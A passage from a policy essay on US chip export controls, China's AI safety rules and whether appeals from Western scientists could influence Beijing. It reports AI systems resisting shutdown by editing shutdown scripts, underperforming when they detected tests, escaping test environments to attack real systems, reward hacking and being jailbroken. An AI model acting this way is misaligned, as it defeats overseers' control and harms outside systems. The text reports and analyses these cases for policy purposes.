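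Chinese factories cannot easily make up the difference. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He runs the controls, so he had a reason to choose a low figure, and output has probably grown since. But Chinese companies behave as if they are short of chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies heard rumours of the November rule and tried to reserve foreign capacity before it arrived. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

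Smuggling is harder to measure because the people involved don't disclose their sales. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. One method is to look for sales that seem too large for their destination. Fedasiuk notes that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI laboratory has its headquarters there. However, this share is weak evidence of smuggling, because many companies use Singapore offices to pay for chips that go elsewhere. Nvidia has said that it ships only a small part of those orders to Singapore.

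Investigators can also follow one buyer. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years according to The Tech Portal, and at least $7.5 billion in total according to ChinaTalk. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China and is under criminal investigation. A third method is to examine the models. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that Chinese developers had trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that they could only rent or smuggle. This is good evidence that they used the chips, but not of whether they rented or smuggled them.

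The November rule had some effect almost immediately. TSMC and Samsung paused shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and several phone makers, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Earlier that month, the American company Oracle had cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after officials raised concerns.

It is unclear whether BIS will enforce the rule consistently, since it has given no criteria for granting licences. The rule exempts computing power used only for recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a person sees next, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. The operator of the two largest relevant sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A company could use the same chips both to rank videos and to train a model,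 and an inspector would need detailed records to notice. Chinese companies can also still rent from data centres inside the United States. If they move there, the rule will lose almost all of its benefit.

### Fewer chips and better models

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how long it delays Chinese compute from reaching a given level. For every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute falls a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title would therefore require stopping somewhat more than half of that rented compute.

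A six-month delay in compute sets model quality back by less than six months. On IFP's figures, each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds about 3.25 months to the American lead in model quality. If the rule stopped all foreign renting and nothing replaced it, Chinese laboratories would lose a third of their frontier compute. The American compute advantage would become one and a half times as large, which would add about 1.9 months to the lead. If distillation then recovered half of the loss, as IFP estimates it has in the past, the measured gap between the best models would grow by only about one month. By the same method, approving the 1.12 million H200s would have shortened the American lead by about 1.3 months before any distillation.

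These are rough calculations. The rented share may be larger by 2028, and past trends may not hold. They still help explain how Chinese models could stay four to eight months behind American ones after four years of controls, despite a much larger gap in compute. Chinese developers with fewer chips have also had strong reasons to find efficient methods, which others can use once they are published.

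The controls have a more direct effect on how many copies of a model a country can run. Military planning, hacking campaigns with thousands of agents and automated AI research need many copies, but a criminal who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one, and a few servers can run even a large open-weight model. Chip controls are therefore much better at limiting what a large organisation can do with AI than at keeping a dangerous model away from individuals. They might also slow recursive self-improvement in China, because a laboratory that automates its research has to run many AI systems as well as the experiments they design.

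### Three reasons to control chips

Supporters of the controls want them for three reasons, and the policy that best serves one of them can undermine another.

The first purpose is to lengthen the American lead, so every chip China doesn't get helps. In the simple model of copying described earlier, ending foreign renting would let the United States slow down for about two months longer without falling behind. This would improve safety if the American government used the two months for safety testing, but not if it kept racing to extend its lead.

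The second reason is that the controls give the United States something to bargain with. China wants the chips, so the United States could offer to sell some in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. This works only if Washington is willing to lift the controls and the Chinese government believes that it is. So far, the conditions the United States has set when relaxing the controls have not required Chinese buyers to develop AI more safely. It took a share of Nvidia's revenue for the H20, and for the H200 it required customer screening and tests of the chips in the United States. BIS (2026) also made security procedures a condition.

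The third is to make later limits enforceable. A future agreement will be easier to check if governments know where the world's advanced chips are. The November rule would help by requiring exporters to report monthly on shipments to American-owned buyers in the five named countries, and data centres everywhere to identify their customers.

But cutting China off can leave outsiders knowing less. When a Chinese laboratory rents chips in Johor, the operator can record its usage and disconnect it. When the laboratory uses Huawei chips in a data centre in western China, foreign governments may not even know how many there are. Someone who mainly wanted enforceable limits might prefer Chinese companies to rent foreign chips under strict conditions, while someone who mainly wanted a longer lead would rather they had no chips at all. The licensing system allows either approach. BIS could, for example,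 trade some of the lead for some influence over safety by letting a Chinese company rent more than 760 chips only if outsiders tested the resulting model for dangerous abilities.

### Whether China will simply make its own

Critics often object that the controls force China to build a chip industry that the United States won't be able to influence. Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, has argued that restricting remote access to chips would backfire.

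China would probably try to replace American chips whatever Washington did. It had been spending heavily on its own chip industry for years before October 2022, and in 2025 the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from buying even the H20. But the effort might not succeed. To make its own substitutes for Nvidia's chips, China would still need lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, which is why the controls cover equipment and memory as well as chips.

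The objection is stronger over longer periods. The controls give Huawei customers, money and experience that it would otherwise have had to win by competing with Nvidia. By the mid-2030s, they could leave China with more and better chips than it would have had without them. Whether that matters depends on when AI becomes most dangerous. Someone who shares Amodei's fear of a disaster within a year would accept a stronger Huawei in 2035 in exchange for slower Chinese progress now. But if AI progresses slowly over decades, the controls may give up a lasting advantage for a temporary one.

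Export controls may also weaken American leverage over Chinese AI, which depends on China wanting American chips. Each new restriction makes Chinese companies less willing to rely on those chips, and an offer to lift the controls will be worth less once SMIC and Huawei can supply what China needs. Selling slightly worse chips was meant to keep Chinese developers dependent, but it also made them more capable. If American leverage is going to shrink anyway, the best time to trade it for concessions is fairly soon.

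The controls also hurt other countries. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) says that Chinese firms dominate the market for renting South-east Asian data centres, so the new rule may leave the region with fewer customers. Analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* think Malaysia has the most to lose. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them. Such threats may work on Malaysia, but the US can't rely on them indefinitely, because its policy depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory.

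### Denial and cooperation

The United States issued the November rule shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' analysts warn that China may retaliate, which could damage a fragile trade truce. A Chinese official who thinks the United States is trying to hold China back permanently may also see American AI safety proposals as part of that effort. China could then refuse talks that would make both countries safer.

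Fedasiuk doubts that China will retaliate over this rule. China says that its laboratories don't smuggle chips or depend on foreign compute, so it would be odd for China to complain about losing access to either. That may make an official protest awkward, but a government that resents the rule can retaliate without giving its real reasons.

How much this drawback matters depends on how likely an agreement would be without the controls. Suppose, as before, that each country has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 19 per cent, and that controls would cut China's risk to 8 per cent by slowing it down. The total would then fall to 17.2 per cent. An agreement would cut each country's risk to 5 per cent, for a total of 9.75 per cent, with or without the controls.

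If an agreement had a 50 per cent chance without the controls, the controls would do more harm than good if they reduced that chance below about 38 per cent. If it had only a 20 per cent chance without them, the controls would be worthwhile even if they made an agreement almost impossible. If the controls made China more willing to negotiate, they would lower the risk in both ways. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who disagree about whether China would ever sign an agreement also disagree about chip controls.

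The example also assumes that slowing China down makes it safer, which may be false. Chip controls limit how much computing Chinese developers can do, but they don't regulate safety practices. A laboratory with too few chips may use all of them to make its models more capable, leaving none for testing. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a hostile rival that is behind but could still win takes the greatest risks, so controls that leave China in that position could raise its risk above the initial 10 per cent instead of lowering it to 8.

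BIS says it wants to keep China from training advanced models because they could be used for more effective weapons, espionage, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Export controls are well suited to limiting these deliberate uses, since an army or spy agency with less computing power can do less. Controls would reduce the risk of an accident in a Chinese laboratory only if they delayed dangerous systems long enough for somebody to find out how to build them safely, and if Chinese developers then used those methods.

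## How China treats AI risk

Chip controls limit how much computing Chinese developers can do, but how carefully they do it depends mostly on the Chinese state and on the developers themselves. China regulates ordinary AI products more tightly than the United States does, though people who say that China won't pause often picture a country with no restraints on AI. Its restraints are weaker for catastrophic risks, which Chinese officials now describe in some detail while imposing few binding duties on the companies that might cause them. Beijing also shows little sign of wanting to slow AI development, but that does not mean it is racing to build superintelligence.

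### What a chatbot needs before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began with the algorithms that choose what people see online. Since March 2022, companies have had to file details of any algorithm that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and their own assessment of its security. In August 2023, interim measures on generative AI extended this system to chatbots, image generators and similar services. Providers must train their models on lawfully obtained data and keep them from producing forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment. In practice, a large public service can't launch until the authorities accept its filing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

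A national standard describes how to do the assessment. It lists 31 risks, most of them kinds of unwanted content, and requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions. The model has to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 per cent of those on a list it should answer. These pass marks apply only to the text a model produces, so a model able to break out of a test environment could still pass if its answers were acceptable.

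The 2023 measures also leave a large gap, because they don't apply to companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have an accident during an internal test, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, with a model that the measures don't yet cover.

Most of the later rules also concern products and their users. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-made content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and monitoring risks more closely, but adds no specific duties for AI developers. Rules on human-like services, such as chatbots that act as friends or lovers, took effect on 15 July 2026.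 They ban AI partners for minors (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). An earlier draft would also have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to hand the conversation to a human if a user talked about suicide.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC did not rush to make further binding law after its generative AI rules. The agency has preferred to work through a technical standards committee, TC260, which also wrote China's main official documents on catastrophic risk.

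### Loss of control in official documents

TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The second version, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the framework was meant partly to protect humanity's long-term survival, China Daily reports.

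TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, and is much less speculative about dangerous behaviour than the first version. It describes models that refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script, models that deliberately did badly when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of isolation and attacked real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and raises the question of whether humans will be able to predict and control its speed and direction. Amodei had given much the same reasons for slowing down.

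TC260 makes innovation the "first priority", wants regulators to be tolerant towards research, and proposes supervised trials in which companies can make mistakes safely. It also classes foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A Chinese official who sincerely says that China takes AI safety seriously may therefore be referring partly to its access to chips.

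The frameworks don't bind anyone. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the second version as evidence of how Chinese policymakers think, and possibly as a preview of future standards and regulations. That version also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). These levels are useful only if a high rating leads to action, and so far no one is required to act on one.

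China's top leaders have become more explicit about AI risk too. At an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The government had already added AI to the dangers officials should watch for under the national emergency plan. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi spoke publicly of "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. She doubts it shows concern about alignment as Western researchers understand it. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

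An essay of 13 September 2026 by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, shows this ambiguity. According to The Korea Times, he warned that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", and that American models could find weaknesses in its infrastructure. He mainly feared what foreigners might do with AI, so he might want stronger Chinese models as quickly as possible. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's idea of safety includes aims that people in freer societies would consider unsafe.

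People inside the Chinese system disagree about how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control, but made this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term (*AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore). Some officials have since been more worried. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, said that frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems needed particular vigilance (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

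The first practical requirements are for AI agents. In May 2026, the CAC and two other government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions to users. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, told Reuters would be the world's first. The standard would close much of the gap in the 2023 measures if it requires developers to test agents before using them internally, but it would not apply to the most dangerous experiments if it covers only finished products.

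### What Chinese laboratories disclose and do

Chinese developers publish very little about the safety of particular models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a safety result for only 31 of them and no safety disclosure at all for 813, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the 31 results were available by launch day.

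The percentage probably makes the Chinese companies look somewhat worse than they are, because a minor variant counts as much as a flagship model. They may also have run tests without publishing them, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. Its stronger finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of the most worrying abilities: helping with cyberattacks, helping with biological weapons and escaping control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

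American companies also have more detailed safety frameworks, in which a developer says which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published the closest Chinese equivalent in July 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed a shorter set of voluntary commitments in December 2024, which included testing their models for risks.

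In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. But Meta and xAI, both American, also got a D, and no graded company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so its grades partly overlap with the finding about published tests.

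Outside tests don't have this problem. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in that result, but the British findings are similar. According to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute showed that repeating a request was enough to get past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards. The Chinese state think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

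Weak safeguards mainly increase the risk of misuse, and they matter less in open-weight models because users can remove even good safeguards. The difference between the two countries is much less clear on loss of control. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August 2026, as American models have done elsewhere. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists two updates from its own monitoring platform, which covers both Western and Chinese models. In the May 2026 update, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In the August update, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

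In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched Chinese companies' technical papers for accidents. He found agents that had misused network access and, in some cases, crashed internal systems, but none that had broken out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outsider. Chinese agents do engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as their designers intended. This fault helped cause the Hugging Face attack. A June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence" of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. The companies' papers report no incident like the Hugging Face attack, but this is weak evidence that none has happened in China, because companies choose what to include.

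Some Chinese companies have become more cautious as their models have improved. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In October, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use in cyberattacks. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese labs were fine-tuning open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks, while some American labs slowed their releases over security risks. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as useful to defenders, claiming that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

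The amount of safety research is another sign of how seriously China treats AI risk. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models and identified 11 research groups that wrote a large share of them. Chinese developers can therefore draw on domestic expertise, though they may not use it.

In the earlier example, the chance that a rival might finish first made a slowdown harmful only if the rival was nearly four times as dangerous as an incautious American leader. The evidence above makes it likely that Chinese developers are less careful on average than the three leading American companies, and they are certainly less open. But it doesn't come close to showing a fourfold difference in the risk of catastrophe, especially as the worst known accidents happened at American companies.

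### American rules at the same date

In late 2026 the United States had no general federal law on the safety of frontier models, but some states had passed their own. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Its law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and the penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

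| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before a public launch | Filing and security assessment for many services | No general requirement, though federal officials held up some models in 2026 |
| Labels on AI-made content | Compulsory nationally | No general federal requirement |
| Assessment of catastrophic risks | Recommended | Compulsory for large developers in California |
| Published safety framework | Voluntary | Compulsory for large developers in California |
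| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities | Report to the authorities in California, with no comprehensive federal duty to tell the public |

A company faces more rules in China than in California when it launches a chatbot, but fewer when it trains an exceptionally dangerous model. Neither government requires a company to get permission before training such a model. Colville notes that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed their 2026 incidents despite weak legal oversight, so American openness depends partly on companies' goodwill. China's safety frameworks are voluntary, but much the same is true in most of the United States, so this is not a reason to call China alone unregulated.

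The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already has an office that examines AI models and can hold back a public launch. If China's leaders decided to test models for dangerous abilities, they could add the tests to this process, which would be easier than building a system largely from nothing, as the American government would have to do. But the same office also answers to the Party on censorship, and might care more about a politically embarrassing model than a dangerous one.

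### Whether Beijing would slow down

In September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said that the country gives equal emphasis to development and security (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem (Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). On present evidence, China will not slow down just because Americans think it should.

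China restricts AI when its leaders see a danger to something they value. Its filing system delayed Chinese chatbots in 2023, even though Chinese companies were well behind OpenAI. The leaders accepted the delay because they feared uncontrolled political content. They might accept another if they came to fear uncontrolled AI agents as much.

Open-weight models will be an early test. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Xi urged the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). ASPI notes that his phrase "open source and openness" is a broad political slogan from China's 2017 AI plan, so he may not have been promising to keep every model open. Schaefer sees a commercial and strategic motive, since foreign developers who build on Chinese models may come to depend on Chinese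 technology. About 70 per cent of the adapted models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese one.

She nevertheless expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. In October 2026 Concordia AI concluded that new Chinese export controls on AI would not end open-weight releases. Arcesati had warned that any such restrictions might reflect worry about leaking know-how to foreigners more than about safety. The motive may not matter much to the rest of the world, because a dangerous model kept in China for commercial reasons is still unavailable to a terrorist elsewhere.

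Schaefer thinks, plausibly, that only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open weights. She adds that China's conduct during COVID-19 suggests it would respond to such an incident by shutting other countries out and not sharing what had happened.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

A country can want better AI and refuse to slow down without racing to build superintelligence first. The clearest evidence about Chinese priorities is the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It aims to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and sets adoption targets for AI agents and devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets measure how widely people and businesses use AI, which suggests that the government does not expect superintelligence to be decisive by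 2030.

China's spending also suggests, though less clearly, that it is not racing to build frontier AI. In January 2025, China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). The same month, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. A government fund and a private plan are not directly comparable, and Chinese companies have big plans too. Alibaba, for example, promised 380 billion yuan over three years. The Chinese state has also put much more into chips, including a fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024. But chips are used in phones, cars and weapons as well as for frontier models, and in 2025 Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, which would be odd if it were racing to build such models.

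Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies give away some of their best models. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from it, and compare this to earlier cases in which groups that stood to benefit exaggerated a foreign threat.

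Some Chinese evidence supports this claim, regardless of who promotes it. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with the stated aim of building AI that matches humans generally. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security* quotes Xi telling officials at the April 2025 Politburo session to "face the gaps squarely" and "redouble our efforts" on AI. In April 2026, Chen Yixin described military AI as a key front in the rivalry between great powers (MLex, *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry*, 2026).

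Founders' aims are good evidence that some Chinese companies would build superintelligence if they could. They are weaker evidence about the state's aims, and the state can overrule the companies and controls their access to chips, power and permits. Xi's words are consistent with a race to superintelligence, but also with an ordinary attempt to catch up in an important industry. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue instead that China is pursuing human-level AI by a different route, in which systems learn from factories and cities as well as from text. On that view, AI Plus's emphasis on adoption would be part of that effort, not evidence against it.

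Chinese strategists also write about a race for customers. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often advises officials, wants Chinese companies to take foreign markets with a "land-grabbing" mentality, at a loss if necessary (Di, in *China's AI Strategy*). This race could harm American businesses and give China influence abroad without making a loss of control over AI more likely. It might even favour reliable products, since a customer who suffers an accident can switch to another supplier.

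Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks Americans often confuse these races. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she says that people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for general patterns. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. If Americans treat China's success in robots or downloads as a sign that it is about to win, no lead in frontier models will ever seem large enough.

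Amodei's limit on pacing applies even if China keeps to its normal speed, so evidence that China isn't racing doesn't answer the objection that it won't pause. That evidence does help show whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If Beijing mainly wants growth and control, the situation is closer to a stag hunt, because China has less to gain from reaching superintelligence alone and more reason to hold back if the Americans do. But if it wants superintelligence as a weapon, it would see an American pause as an opportunity.

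### What outsiders cannot see

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from civilian regulators, public speeches and commercial companies. China's army and security services don't file their models with the CAC or publish test results, and outsiders can't say how much of the country's compute they use or what they would do with a system far better than today's. They may be hiding a large project, but a secret effort at the frontier would need many advanced chips, which China is short of, and researchers whose absence DeepSeek or Alibaba would notice. A small military programme would therefore be much easier to hide than a serious attempt to overtake the Americans. The Chinese government has the same difficulty in judging American classified work.

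AI accidents in China are also hard for outsiders to detect. Rules from 2025 require Chinese organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Z.ai kept a public list of the flaws its model had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. If a Chinese AI agent broke out of a test and attacked a foreign company, that company might be the first outsider to learn of it.

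## Whether open letters can influence a rival government

The objection's fourth premise is that rivals will not restrain themselves at the request of Western publics, scientists or firms. Taken literally, this is probably true. No Western letter about AI is known to have changed Chinese policy by itself. But a letter can affect a foreign government that never takes it seriously, and the premise does not cover those cases.

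### Four ways a letter could matter abroad

- **Direct persuasion.** Foreign officials read the appeal, or hear about it, and change their minds.
- **The rival's scientists.** The appeal convinces scientists in the rival country, or gives those who already agree some support. They then advise their own government.
- **The sender's government.** The appeal changes policy at home, and the home government offers the rival a deal. The rival needn't care about the letter, only about the offer.
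- **A norm.** The appeal helps to create a shared expectation about how respectable states behave.

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms develop in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). First, campaigners persuade a few states to adopt a new standard. If enough states do, a "cascade" follows, in which others join largely because they want to look respectable. Finally, people take the standard for granted and stop arguing about it. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Some states also matter more than others. A landmine ban gains much more from the support of a country that has made or used landmines than from one that never has. For limits on frontier AI, the United States and China matter most.

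The fourth premise rules out only direct persuasion. Chinese officials could ignore the July 2026 letter and still accept an offer that Washington made because of it. An objector can reply that the other three ways a letter could influence a rival government don't work either, but that is a separate claim and needs evidence.

### Scientists at Pugwash

On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. Its eleven signatories, nearly all Nobel laureates, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. None of them worked in the Soviet Union. The manifesto failed as direct persuasion, since neither superpower gave up a weapon because of it.

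But the manifesto also called for scientists to meet, and 22 of them gathered in July 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village. Three came from the Soviet Union and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, came from China. The meetings became regular. Participants spoke privately and as individuals, and some advised their governments.

At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, two Americans, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, argued against building missile defences. They said each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles, leaving both less safe. The Soviet participants were not convinced, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected much the same argument from the American defence secretary. In 1972, the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

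Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives some of the credit for the treaty to Soviet scientists who had come to accept the American argument and pressed it on their own government. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to agree, since it was having trouble making its defences work and the United States had started to build its own, which gave Moscow something to bargain for. The meetings probably supplied the argument and some of the people who could make it in Moscow. The process still took eight years, which would be too slow to help if a disaster were expected within one.

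Ideas from Pugwash could also reach leaders much faster. In September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to check a ban on underground nuclear tests. By December, Nikita Khrushchev was offering to put some on Soviet soil. The governments then failed to agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

Evangelista explains this mixture of long delays and sudden results by the way the Soviet state worked. Outsiders had few ways in, but an idea that reached the leader could quickly become policy. In the United States, it was easier to get a hearing and harder to get anything adopted. China today is closer to the Soviet case, so a few well-placed Chinese scientists may matter more than thousands of signatures. (The leader can also drop an idea as quickly as he adopted it.)

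### A Soviet pause that Washington did not join

A state can also appeal to a rival by setting an example. On 6 August 1985, forty years after Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, calling the offer propaganda and pointing out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests. Gorbachev extended the pause several times before resuming tests on 26 February 1987, after nearly 19 months.

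Evangelista traces the pause partly to people with foreign contacts, such as Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, and Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who had founded an international doctors' campaign with a Soviet colleague. In 1986, the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group set up seismic equipment near the main Soviet test site. Foreign appeals helped change a rival's behaviour in this case, although Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and embarrass Reagan.

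The Soviet testing pause did not change American policy while it lasted, but there was no sign that the United States tested more because the Soviets had stopped. On the usual count, it carried out 18 tests in 1984, 17 in 1985 and 14 in 1986. The pause also helped opponents of testing in Congress. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for all but the smallest tests, though it gave up the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in October. Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, but the end of the Cold War explains that vote better than anything Gorbachev did in 1985.

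The Soviet Union's 19-month moratorium on nuclear testing is the closest historical parallel to a national AI pause, and it gives some support to the objection that rivals would not follow one. The Soviet Union asked the United States to stop testing too, and it didn't. The Soviet Union could wait because it already had tens of thousands of working warheads, and missing some tests did not make them useless. A country that paused AI development would lose a lead of a few months much sooner.

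### The pledge not to blow up satellites

In April 2022, the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles fired from Earth. Russia had carried out such a test five months earlier, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Canada made the same promise within weeks. Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France followed that year, and by the end of 2023, 37 states had made the promise, including every member of the European Union. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make it.

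China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Those three and the United States are the only countries that have ever destroyed a satellite this way, so their commitments mattered most, but only the United States, which started the campaign, had joined. The 37 states that had joined made up 19 per cent of the UN's members, well short of Finnemore and Sikkink's third, and most were American allies that had no such weapon. A vote in the General Assembly commits a state to much less than a promise about its own missiles does, so the 155 votes matter little.

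The pledge may make China or Russia more reluctant to test again, because most of the world has now said it disapproves. Nobody can yet tell how strong that effect is. For AI, the likely equivalent is a standard that Britain, Canada and Japan adopt quickly and China doesn't. Such a standard would cover few frontier models beyond the American ones, though countries that host data centres might also adopt it.

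### Gene-edited babies in Shenzhen

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to protect them from HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists promptly published a joint statement that called the experiment crazy and urged the authorities to act. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The court had to use that charge because Chinese criminal law had no offence that covered what he had done. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited embryo in a woman has been a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

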